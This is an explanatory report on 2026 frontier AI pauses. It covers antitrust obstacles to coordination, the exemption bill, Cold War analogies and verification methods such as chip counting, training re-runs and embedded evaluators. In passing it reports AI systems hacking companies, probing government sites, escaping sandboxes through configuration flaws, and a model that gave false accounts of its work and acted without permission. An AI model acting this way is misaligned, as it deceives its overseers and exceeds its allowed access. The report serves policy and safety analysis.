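Amodei and Altman differed in September on whether competition law lets rival labs agree to slow down. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate between the labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

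Amodei and Altman may both have been right, because they were talking about different things. Holland & Knight points out that Amodei had suggested labs might coordinate on how much compute they use for training, how they structure training runs and how far they let AI improve AI. Those are direct limits on development. Altman was talking about starting work that would give people confidence in the labs' safety, and a lab can do much of that by itself. In November, however, OpenAI proposed common limits on capability, for which it would probably need a waiver.

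*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Even without an exemption, Section 1 doesn't stop a lab from letting evaluators in, delaying its own model or supporting a strict law, so a lab that does none of these can't blame competition law.

There is some evidence, though, that fear of the law has stopped labs from cooperating when they wanted to. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, he said the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. American labs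 have a strong commercial interest in preventing Chinese companies from copying their models, so a lack of interest probably doesn't explain their caution. Neither source is neutral, however. Meserole represents companies that an exemption would help, and the article was written by people who helped develop the proposal for one.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. An article in Lawfare suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues more generally that the risk of scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

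The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce this fear by publishing guidance. In late 2024 they withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and have since asked for public comments on the subject. They had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security published its article, some time after July 2026. Felstead wants any new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

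Even helpful guidance would offer only partial protection, because customers and states could still sue. The agencies issued guidance on cybersecurity in April 2014, saying that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about attacks. Companies remained unsure of their legal position, and Congress passed an explicit exemption 20 months later.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Private lawsuits are already a risk. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which will leave subscribers with less for their money. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription since 12 September, according to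 Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026).

The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' own statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other leaders' replies were the acceptance.

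They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the labs knew they were coordinating, and that OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one shows intent. If courts accept this reasoning, executives will have good reason to stop discussing the legality of a pause in public, which would make an open agreement harder to reach.

The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", though they don't claim that the labs' safety concerns are fake. Their argument closely resembles the Supreme Court's objection to the engineers' defence. They are asking for triple damages and a ban on joint limits on development speed, computing power, training and release dates. Under the ban, each company could still slow down on its own for safety reasons.

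The case looks weak so far. The leaders endorsed different parts of Amodei's plan, and none of them named a limit, so it is hard to say what they agreed to. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show any harm, since Anthropic released a new model four days after they sued. But if the labs signed a shared limit on training, the plaintiffs could point to specific terms, which they can't do now. No court had ruled when Arab48 reported on the claims on 21 September, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December.

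### The exemption in the defence bill

Congress could remove much of the risk by passing an antitrust exemption, and members of both parties have drafted one. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted it on 13 July as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Representative Bob Latta proposed very similar wording in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee). On 23 July, the three and Representative George Whitesides introduced a separate bill. The announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), emphasised protecting American models from foreign copying.

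The bill would also cover a pause. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could agree to delay or limit the training, development, use or release of AI if they met certain conditions. They would have to:

- target a listed risk, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system, or self-improvement that could lead to such dangers;
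- have no other purpose that played more than an insubstantial part;
- notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction;
- prove, if anyone sued, that they had acted in good faith and only for that purpose.

The condition about purpose could be hard to meet. A lab that has fallen behind benefits from a pause that stops the leader, and the leader benefits if the others can't catch up. Plaintiffs could therefore almost always point to a commercial motive, and the labs would have to prove that it had little influence on their decision to pause.

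The Justice Department could also ask a court to block an honest pause if it was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. Those risks include China developing or deploying AI in ways that seriously threaten national security. An administration that opposed a pause could therefore argue that slowing the American labs would help China. The bill would keep the companies' notices secret, so the public might not learn why the labs had stopped.

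The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), a summary from the office of Senator Adam Schiff, one of the bill's sponsors, lists boycotts among the conduct that would stay illegal. That may limit how labs could enforce a pause, since an agreement to stop doing business with a lab that broke it could count as a boycott.

The defence amendment is worded more narrowly than the separate bill. The amendment protects companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay, while the bill explicitly protects the agreement to delay. A lab relying on the amendment might be allowed to discuss a pause but less clearly allowed to commit to one.

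Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. It had not become law by then. In November, members of Congress were still pressing for changes to the year-end defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and it is unclear whether the exemption will survive. If it doesn't, its supporters will have to start again when a new Congress meets in January.

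Even a broad exemption would only permit a deal. The exemption wouldn't require any lab to join the deal or keep to it, and it wouldn't bind the European Commission.

### What rivals can safely discuss

The steps labs took in 2026 are mostly the legally safer ones. A lab can host embedded evaluators without coordinating with its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic published their perplexity figures, which is probably safer than swapping them in private, as long as neither used the figures to settle future plans with the other. Sharing test methods and incident warnings is also defensible, though the labs should not discuss prices, training schedules or release dates.

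A standards body such as SAFA carries more risk, depending on who controls it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to vote down a rule allowing plastic conduit. They cited safety, but the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against them. Independent staff and open procedures would help SAFA avoid suspicion that its founders were using safety rules to keep out smaller companies like Cohere.

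A shared limit on compute, capability or release dates is the legally riskiest thing for rivals to agree on, and it is also what a pause or a pacing agreement most needs. Encouragement from officials wouldn't make such a limit legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House's instruction to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to first reach a consensus among themselves would therefore be a poor defence in court.

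A legal mandate is different because the labs would be obeying a law rather than making a deal. Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), so the labs could campaign together for such a law. But Congress or a regulator would have to set the limit, because a law that merely encouraged the labs to agree on one would leave them exposed to antitrust liability unless it explicitly exempted them.

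## Is a lab that pauses alone disarming unilaterally?

A lab that wants to slow down takes the least legal risk by doing it alone. Critics often compare this to unilateral disarmament, in which a country scraps its weapons while its enemies keep theirs, and so becomes weaker without making the world more peaceful.

### The argument and its premises

Applied to a lab, the argument has three premises:

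1. A lab that stops will lose its lead to labs that carry on.
2. The danger will remain, because the others are building the same technology.
3. The least careful developers will gain the most.

If all three are true, a lab that pauses alone gives up its influence and gets nothing for it.

Anthropic made this argument about labs in February 2026, when it dropped its general promise to pause. Politicians usually make it about countries, as Bessent did when he said America can't pause because China won't. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. Amodei also makes it about countries, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

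An American lab that paused for six weeks might fall behind another American lab, but it would hardly give China the lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei says the leading American labs are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Other estimates put China's lag at roughly four to nine months, still longer than six weeks. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and particularly doubts that Chinese labs would push the frontier much further if they reached it.

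Whether a lab loses its lead depends mostly on how long it stops. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because the model lagged behind rivals at tasks such as coding, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy*. In late October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 59, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026). So a two-month delay needn't ruin a lab, though Google presumably kept improving the model in that time, which a lab that paused training couldn't do.

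The second premise is only partly true, because a lab that stops removes the danger from its own models. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and shutting those agents down would prevent them from doing more. In Gan's model, a slowdown by two of five labs lowered the risk noticeably, though most of it remained.

The third premise depends on which lab would take the lead. If Anthropic stopped, it would probably be OpenAI or Google, and neither is obviously the least careful developer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes, however, that Gemini hacked three companies in May and that Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. A leader's pause can also slow its followers if they have been copying its methods, as the follower does in Gan's scenario. But this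 works only if the leader stops revealing new methods, and a careless lab with enough compute of its own could still catch up.

### Five Cold War cases

The United States and the Soviet Union tried several kinds of restraint, and the results varied more than the disarmament argument would suggest.

| Case | Restraint | Response | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests | All three held back for almost three years, then the Soviet Union resumed | Monitoring from a distance, no inspectors |
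| Kennedy's suspension, 1963 | The US promised no more tests in the atmosphere if others held back too | A treaty within two months | Monitoring from a distance |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | The US gave up biological weapons | The Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly broke it | None |
| Bush–Gorbachev initiatives, 1991 | The US withdrew most of its short-range nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union announced similar steps eight days later | None |
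| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both sides destroyed a whole class of missiles | Simultaneous, under the treaty | Inspectors on site for 13 years |

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, just after finishing a large series of tests and shortly before the Americans were due to begin one. The Americans went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. By early November the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped while they negotiated a ban. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

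On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of nuclear tests that included the largest bomb ever exploded. It had announced the tests only a day or two earlier, but must have been preparing for months. The Americans resumed underground tests within two weeks, but did not start a large atmospheric series until April 1962. President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. He also complained that a free society can't keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that may never happen.

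An AI lab that paused would face both problems. Its rivals could prepare during the pause without breaking it, and its own researchers might get bored and leave. But the moratorium held for 34 months without inspectors, and it ended with an announcement rather than a secret test. It set the Americans back some months, but they did not lose the arms race.

Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. He announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either, and that talks would open in Moscow. On 5 August, the American, British and Soviet governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments had failed to agree on how many inspections an underground ban would need, so they left underground tests out. Both superpowers conducted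 more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty reduced fallout and lasted, but it didn't stop anyone from developing new weapons.

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 is the best case for the sceptics. The United States destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

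Ken Alibek, once a senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon. This is a serious problem for one-sided restraint, because rivals who think it is fake have no reason to copy it. But the Americans gave up little, because their generals considered biological weapons unreliable and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The 1991 initiatives are closer to what a frightened lab might hope for. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, both governments worried that the Soviet Union might lose control of its nuclear weapons. On 27 September President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. President Gorbachev replied with similar promises on 5 October. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of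 service much faster than they could have negotiated a treaty. But nobody inspected the withdrawals, and American officials later complained that Russia hadn't kept all of its promises.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a mutual agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, shows what inspection can add. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile from about 2008, which would mean the serious cheating began after inspections ended in 2001. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

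In 1963 and 1991 the country that moved first would have been safe even if nobody had followed, because it kept a large nuclear arsenal. A lab considering a pause should therefore ask how much it would lose if its rivals didn't pause too. The historical cases are few and well known, so we can't infer from them how often one-sided restraint works.

### Small steps that invite a response

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to start reducing tension without trusting the other. He set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* and called it GRIT, usually expanded as "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". It works roughly like this:

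1. One side announces that it intends to reduce tension, and describes a small step before taking it.
2. It takes that step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything.
3. It invites the other side to respond, and makes its own step easy to check.
4. It keeps going with small steps for a while even if it gets no response.
5. If the other side responds, it takes larger steps. If the other side takes advantage, it responds firmly but no more than it needs to, and then tries again.

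The side going first keeps enough strength throughout to protect itself. Osgood therefore wasn't proposing unilateral disarmament, even though every step begins unilaterally.

A small unconditional step gives the rival some evidence about what the first side wants, and the first side loses little if the rival ignores it. Under a conditional commitment, by contrast, nothing happens until somebody else moves. A policy of simply copying the other side can leave two suspicious rivals retaliating against each other forever.

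The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that events in 1963 followed much the same pattern. After Kennedy's speech, the Soviet government stopped jamming the Voice of America, and ten days after the speech the two countries set up a hotline. But the missile crisis had frightened both leaders, who might have reached a treaty anyway. Psychologists have also tested Osgood's ideas in the laboratory and found that announced conciliatory moves can increase cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. But the subjects were students playing for small stakes, so the results are weak evidence of what companies will do with billions of dollars at risk.

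A lab could apply the method by announcing a two-week delay to one training run, letting an outsider confirm it, and offering two more weeks if a named rival did the same. The first step would use up at most about 15% of a three-month lead but could erase a two-week lead, so closely matched labs would need to start with something smaller. Anthropic's September promise to host embedded evaluators, which Altman quickly matched, was a small public step of this kind.

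### How a lab differs from a state

A weapon in storage mainly threatens other people, but a frontier model can also harm the company building it, and everyone else, if the company loses control of it. Even Amodei accepts that the disarmament argument has a limit, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI couldn't be built safely. When a lab gives up a model it can't control, it removes a hazard rather than losing an advantage.

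A lab may not know which kind of model it has. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to find out in time if it can't. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If Amodei would still oppose it, his objection isn't really about unilateral disarmament.

A pause is also easier to reverse than disarmament. A country that dismantles its missiles has to build new ones to rearm, but a paused lab still has its chips, models and staff. It can also stop one kind of training and continue others. In these respects, it is more like a government that suspends nuclear tests than one that destroys its arsenal.

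Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, offers another comparison, from Formula One. When officials show a yellow flag, the drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Siegler admits that the comparison is imperfect because the labs have no formal agreement. The ban on overtaking matters most here because it lets drivers slow down without losing their places, a protection that a lab pausing alone does not have.

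A lab is weaker than a state in some ways, because its shareholders can sell and its researchers can join a rival the same month it pauses, taking what they know with them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, but since November it has also had public shareholders. But a paused lab keeps selling its existing models, so it doesn't lose all its income. The serious losses would come later, if customers found something better elsewhere.

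Labs are also subject to governments. Congress could order every American lab to match Anthropic, whereas no one could order the Soviet Union to match Nixon. A lab might therefore gain from going first even if no rival volunteered to follow, as long as its example made such a law more likely.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrained themselves in 2026, though neither stopped all development.

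| Lab and dates | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Some internal use of frontier models and some reinforcement learning | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; longer for its largest run |
| Anthropic, after its July incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for most of the training |
| OpenAI, September–October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
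| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled |
| Anthropic, November–January | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it when it succeeds. It usually follows pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, as was much of the work on Astra, a model that might have had "critical" hacking abilities. Smaller training runs continued.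 OpenAI gave no figure for what the changes cost, but reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring, which continues after the pause, also needs about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers.

Anthropic had said four days earlier that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 1 September it revealed that it had paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A few environments were still paused in September.

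These two summer pauses probably arose independently. Anthropic's seems to have begun before OpenAI announced its own, and each company was responding to incidents involving its own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry instead attributed the pauses to the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which both companies had endorsed within hours of its publication. The letter and the incidents came so close together that it is hard to separate their effects.

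OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered internal use as well as training, so it also held back research that relied on the newest models. Work restarted on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11-day pause must therefore have begun around 20 September, about five days before OpenAI announced it.

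OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. One was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So even an 11-day pause led to useful repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

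During the pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

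Anthropic's latest delay is longer, and no accident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Mathur adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. It has also set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

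Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay in such a close race. But Anthropic had released new models three weeks before the announcement, and one of them led the Artificial Analysis index, so the company was slowing down from a strong position. The delay applied to pre-training but not to its other research.

### Did anyone follow?

Google kept releasing models. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October, the day OpenAI resumed training, and announced Carbon on 28 October, in the month OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. On 18 November, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* announced a model that scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

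Google must have done much of the work on these models earlier, so their release doesn't show how fast it is training now. Google also took some care, offering Carbon first to selected cybersecurity professionals. But it doesn't seem to have announced any pause in training to match OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

A lab that is behind may treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Google, for example, had been trying to catch up for months. In April, as Anthropic pulled ahead with Claude Mythos Preview, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster, a person familiar with the meeting told Reuters.

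Anthropic didn't pause when OpenAI did, either. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the middle of OpenAI's pause. By 5 December, only five days after Anthropic announced its own delay, no rival had announced a matching one. OpenAI published its own call for guardrails on the same day as Amodei's essay, which is some support for a common policy but doesn't slow any training.

The 2026 record is therefore mixed for the disarmament argument. Rivals carried on, as the argument predicts, and Google briefly took first place. But OpenAI and Anthropic remained among the leaders after their pauses. Those pauses were too short to show what would happen to a lab that paused for six months.

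### The case for stopping first

The strongest reason for a lab to pause alone is that it would raise the alarm. Lab leaders have warned for years that AI could be catastrophic while continuing to build it, so people have reasonably wondered how seriously to take the warnings. A pause is more believable than a warning because the lab has to give something up, as Williams and Freund pointed out.

A pause warns other labs more effectively when the lab explains the reason for it. OpenAI described specific faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and other labs could look for the same faults in their own models. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its November delay, so rivals learned that it wanted a higher standard, but not that it had found a new danger. Waiting for an incident before pausing is hardly better, though, because the next one might be much worse than the break-in at Hugging Face.

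Governments may also respond to a pause. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, called for a German AI safety institute. The model's hacking abilities might have alarmed her even if Anthropic had released it. The Trump administration arranged the White House Accord during OpenAI's September pause, but Trump also refused to slow American development that month. If governments ignore a pause, the lab has given up development time for a warning that changed little.

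A pause can also help a lab keep its staff. In 2026, OpenAI lost several people who had worked on safety and ethics, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would leave without a pause. This is the opposite of Kennedy's complaint about idle scientists, but both could be true, because a short pause might reassure researchers who are worried about safety, while a long one might drive away those who mainly want to build new models.

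Amodei describes how one lab's responsible practices could influence rivals through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even if Amodei is right, this could slow the whole industry only if researchers cared about pauses as much as pay, compute and interesting work.

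Anthropic objects that a lab that falls behind can no longer influence the field or study the best models. This is a convincing argument against a long or indefinite pause. It is much less convincing against a pause of a few weeks, because the lab still has its best models and can put more people on safety, as Anthropic is now doing.

Some critics also think that a pause can serve as a warning only once, and that a lab should save it for when others are likely to follow. But OpenAI has already paused twice and expects to "hit pause" again. If short pauses become frequent, they may come to look like routine maintenance and stop serving as warnings.

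Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer pauses a good first step, but told Nolan that the frontier needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. For example, OpenAI announced its September pause about five days after it began, and reported on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A rival that relied on these announcements to match the pause would have started late, and might have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

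## How compliance could be checked

If rivals could have watched OpenAI's training stop and restart, they wouldn't have had to rely on its announcements. A joint pause would need checks on at least four claims:

- no party is carrying out a forbidden training run;
- the chips that each party has declared are all the chips it has;
- the work that may continue isn't a cover for work that may not;
- AI isn't speeding up AI research by more than the agreement allows.

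The last claim is by far the hardest to check. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, but a model that gives a researcher a good idea may leave only a chat log as evidence.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They assume that both governments strongly want a deal and that either could use a state's resources to cheat. They think inspectors could probably verify many agreements even if verification were needed very soon, although most of the technical methods require years of research. This is possible because access can often replace technology. For example, an inspector who can enter a data centre and count the chips doesn't need chips that report their own location.

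### Counting the chips

Verification would probably start with declarations, in which each party lists its data centres, the chips in each, and who uses them. A declaration is weak evidence by itself, but inspectors can compare it with chipmakers' sales records. A party could still omit smuggled chips or chips bought through shell companies. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few factories can make advanced chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inventories could begin now, though older chips are harder to trace. An inventory built from Nvidia's records would also miss Chinese chips like the ones Meituan used to train LongCat 2.0.

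Inspectors could visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. Governments could start this immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. Cameras would reveal a missing rack of chips, but not what the remaining chips were computing. They would also be no use at undeclared sites.

A chip could also report its own rough location. Servers in known places send it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the reply must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could answer from a different machine while the real chip worked elsewhere. Nvidia announced location software in December 2025, but it is optional, so a customer who wants to cheat won't install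 it. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this method.

Finding undeclared sites is mainly a job for intelligence agencies, which can use satellite images, electricity data, purchase records, intercepted messages and informants. A cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's common H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts and is hard to hide, but one with 5,000 draws about 7 megawatts and looks like any other data centre. Agencies already do this work, but they may be reluctant to show their evidence because doing so could expose a source.

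### Checking what the chips are doing

An electricity meter would be enough to check that a data centre had switched off. But labs want to keep selling their existing models, and it is harder to check that a data centre has stopped training while it still serves customers, because the same chips can do both.

One way inspectors could check compliance is by accounting for how the chips' time was used. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for an H100. A forbidden run would then take about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has about 438 million chip-hours in six months, so the run would use 16% of them, and inspectors would have to account for at least 84% of the chip-hours to rule it out. Lower limits require much more thorough inspection. If the limit were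 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to account for more than 98%.

Inspectors could check a lab's account of what its chips did by re-running samples of the work. The lab saves copies of its model at intervals during training. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training from the saved copy with the same data, and compares the results. If 16% of the declared intervals are fake and a re-run always exposes a fake, inspectors who take 20 samples have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only 1.6% are fake, the chance falls to 28%, and inspectors need about 186 samples to reach 95%.

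Re-running would miss work on chips outside the declared inventory. Chips also give slightly different results each time, which leaves some room for fraud. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud caught a wide range of faked records with a related method, but they worked with GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards. Between states, the re-runs would also need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak their code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

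Power meters can provide some evidence of training without revealing the code. Thousands of chips training one model tend to compute and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, while power use from serving customers is more irregular. But a cheater could run dummy work to hide the pattern, and some operators already smooth these swings to protect the grid. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would catch a determined state. The readings would work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn the power pattern each kind of job produces.

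Limiting network traffic looks more promising. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Serving text to customers needs little outside bandwidth, since even a million tokens (words or pieces of words) a second amount to only a few megabytes a second. Training across many groups needs far more, because the chips must keep exchanging their changes to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full exchange at two bytes per parameter comes to two terabytes. Scher and Thiergart think operators could limit traffic this way with small changes to existing equipment.

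But developers are finding ways to exchange less data during training. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that matched ordinary training in a small test while communicating 500 times less. Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem, because models spend much of it generating text, which looks much like serving customers.

A more ambitious method is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it connects to. Scher and Thiergart call this family of devices FlexHEG and estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. A state would try to break the casing or hide a flaw in the design, so both sides would need to examine how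 the devices were made.

People can report things that no instrument measures. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are available now and can cover almost any claim. Defectors, for example, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If 300 employees know about a forbidden run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 95%. If only 20 know, the chance is 18%. A lab could evade this check by telling few people, which will get easier as AI does more of the research.

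### Evaluators inside the labs

Private labs can't inspect each other, and competition law makes it risky for them to exchange training plans. An evaluator who worked inside several labs could report whether each was keeping to a limit without revealing much else. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Its employees may talk to METR's six-person team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic generally tries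 to share such details when the stakes justify it. The team works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can publicly say that the removal was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say.

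OpenAI divided the work between four organisations, with a separate agreement for each.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls | Six people for four months |
| METR | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and whether its systems can recognise such behaviour | Freedom to choose its tests for the first part; second part still under discussion in November |
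| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Six weeks on site |
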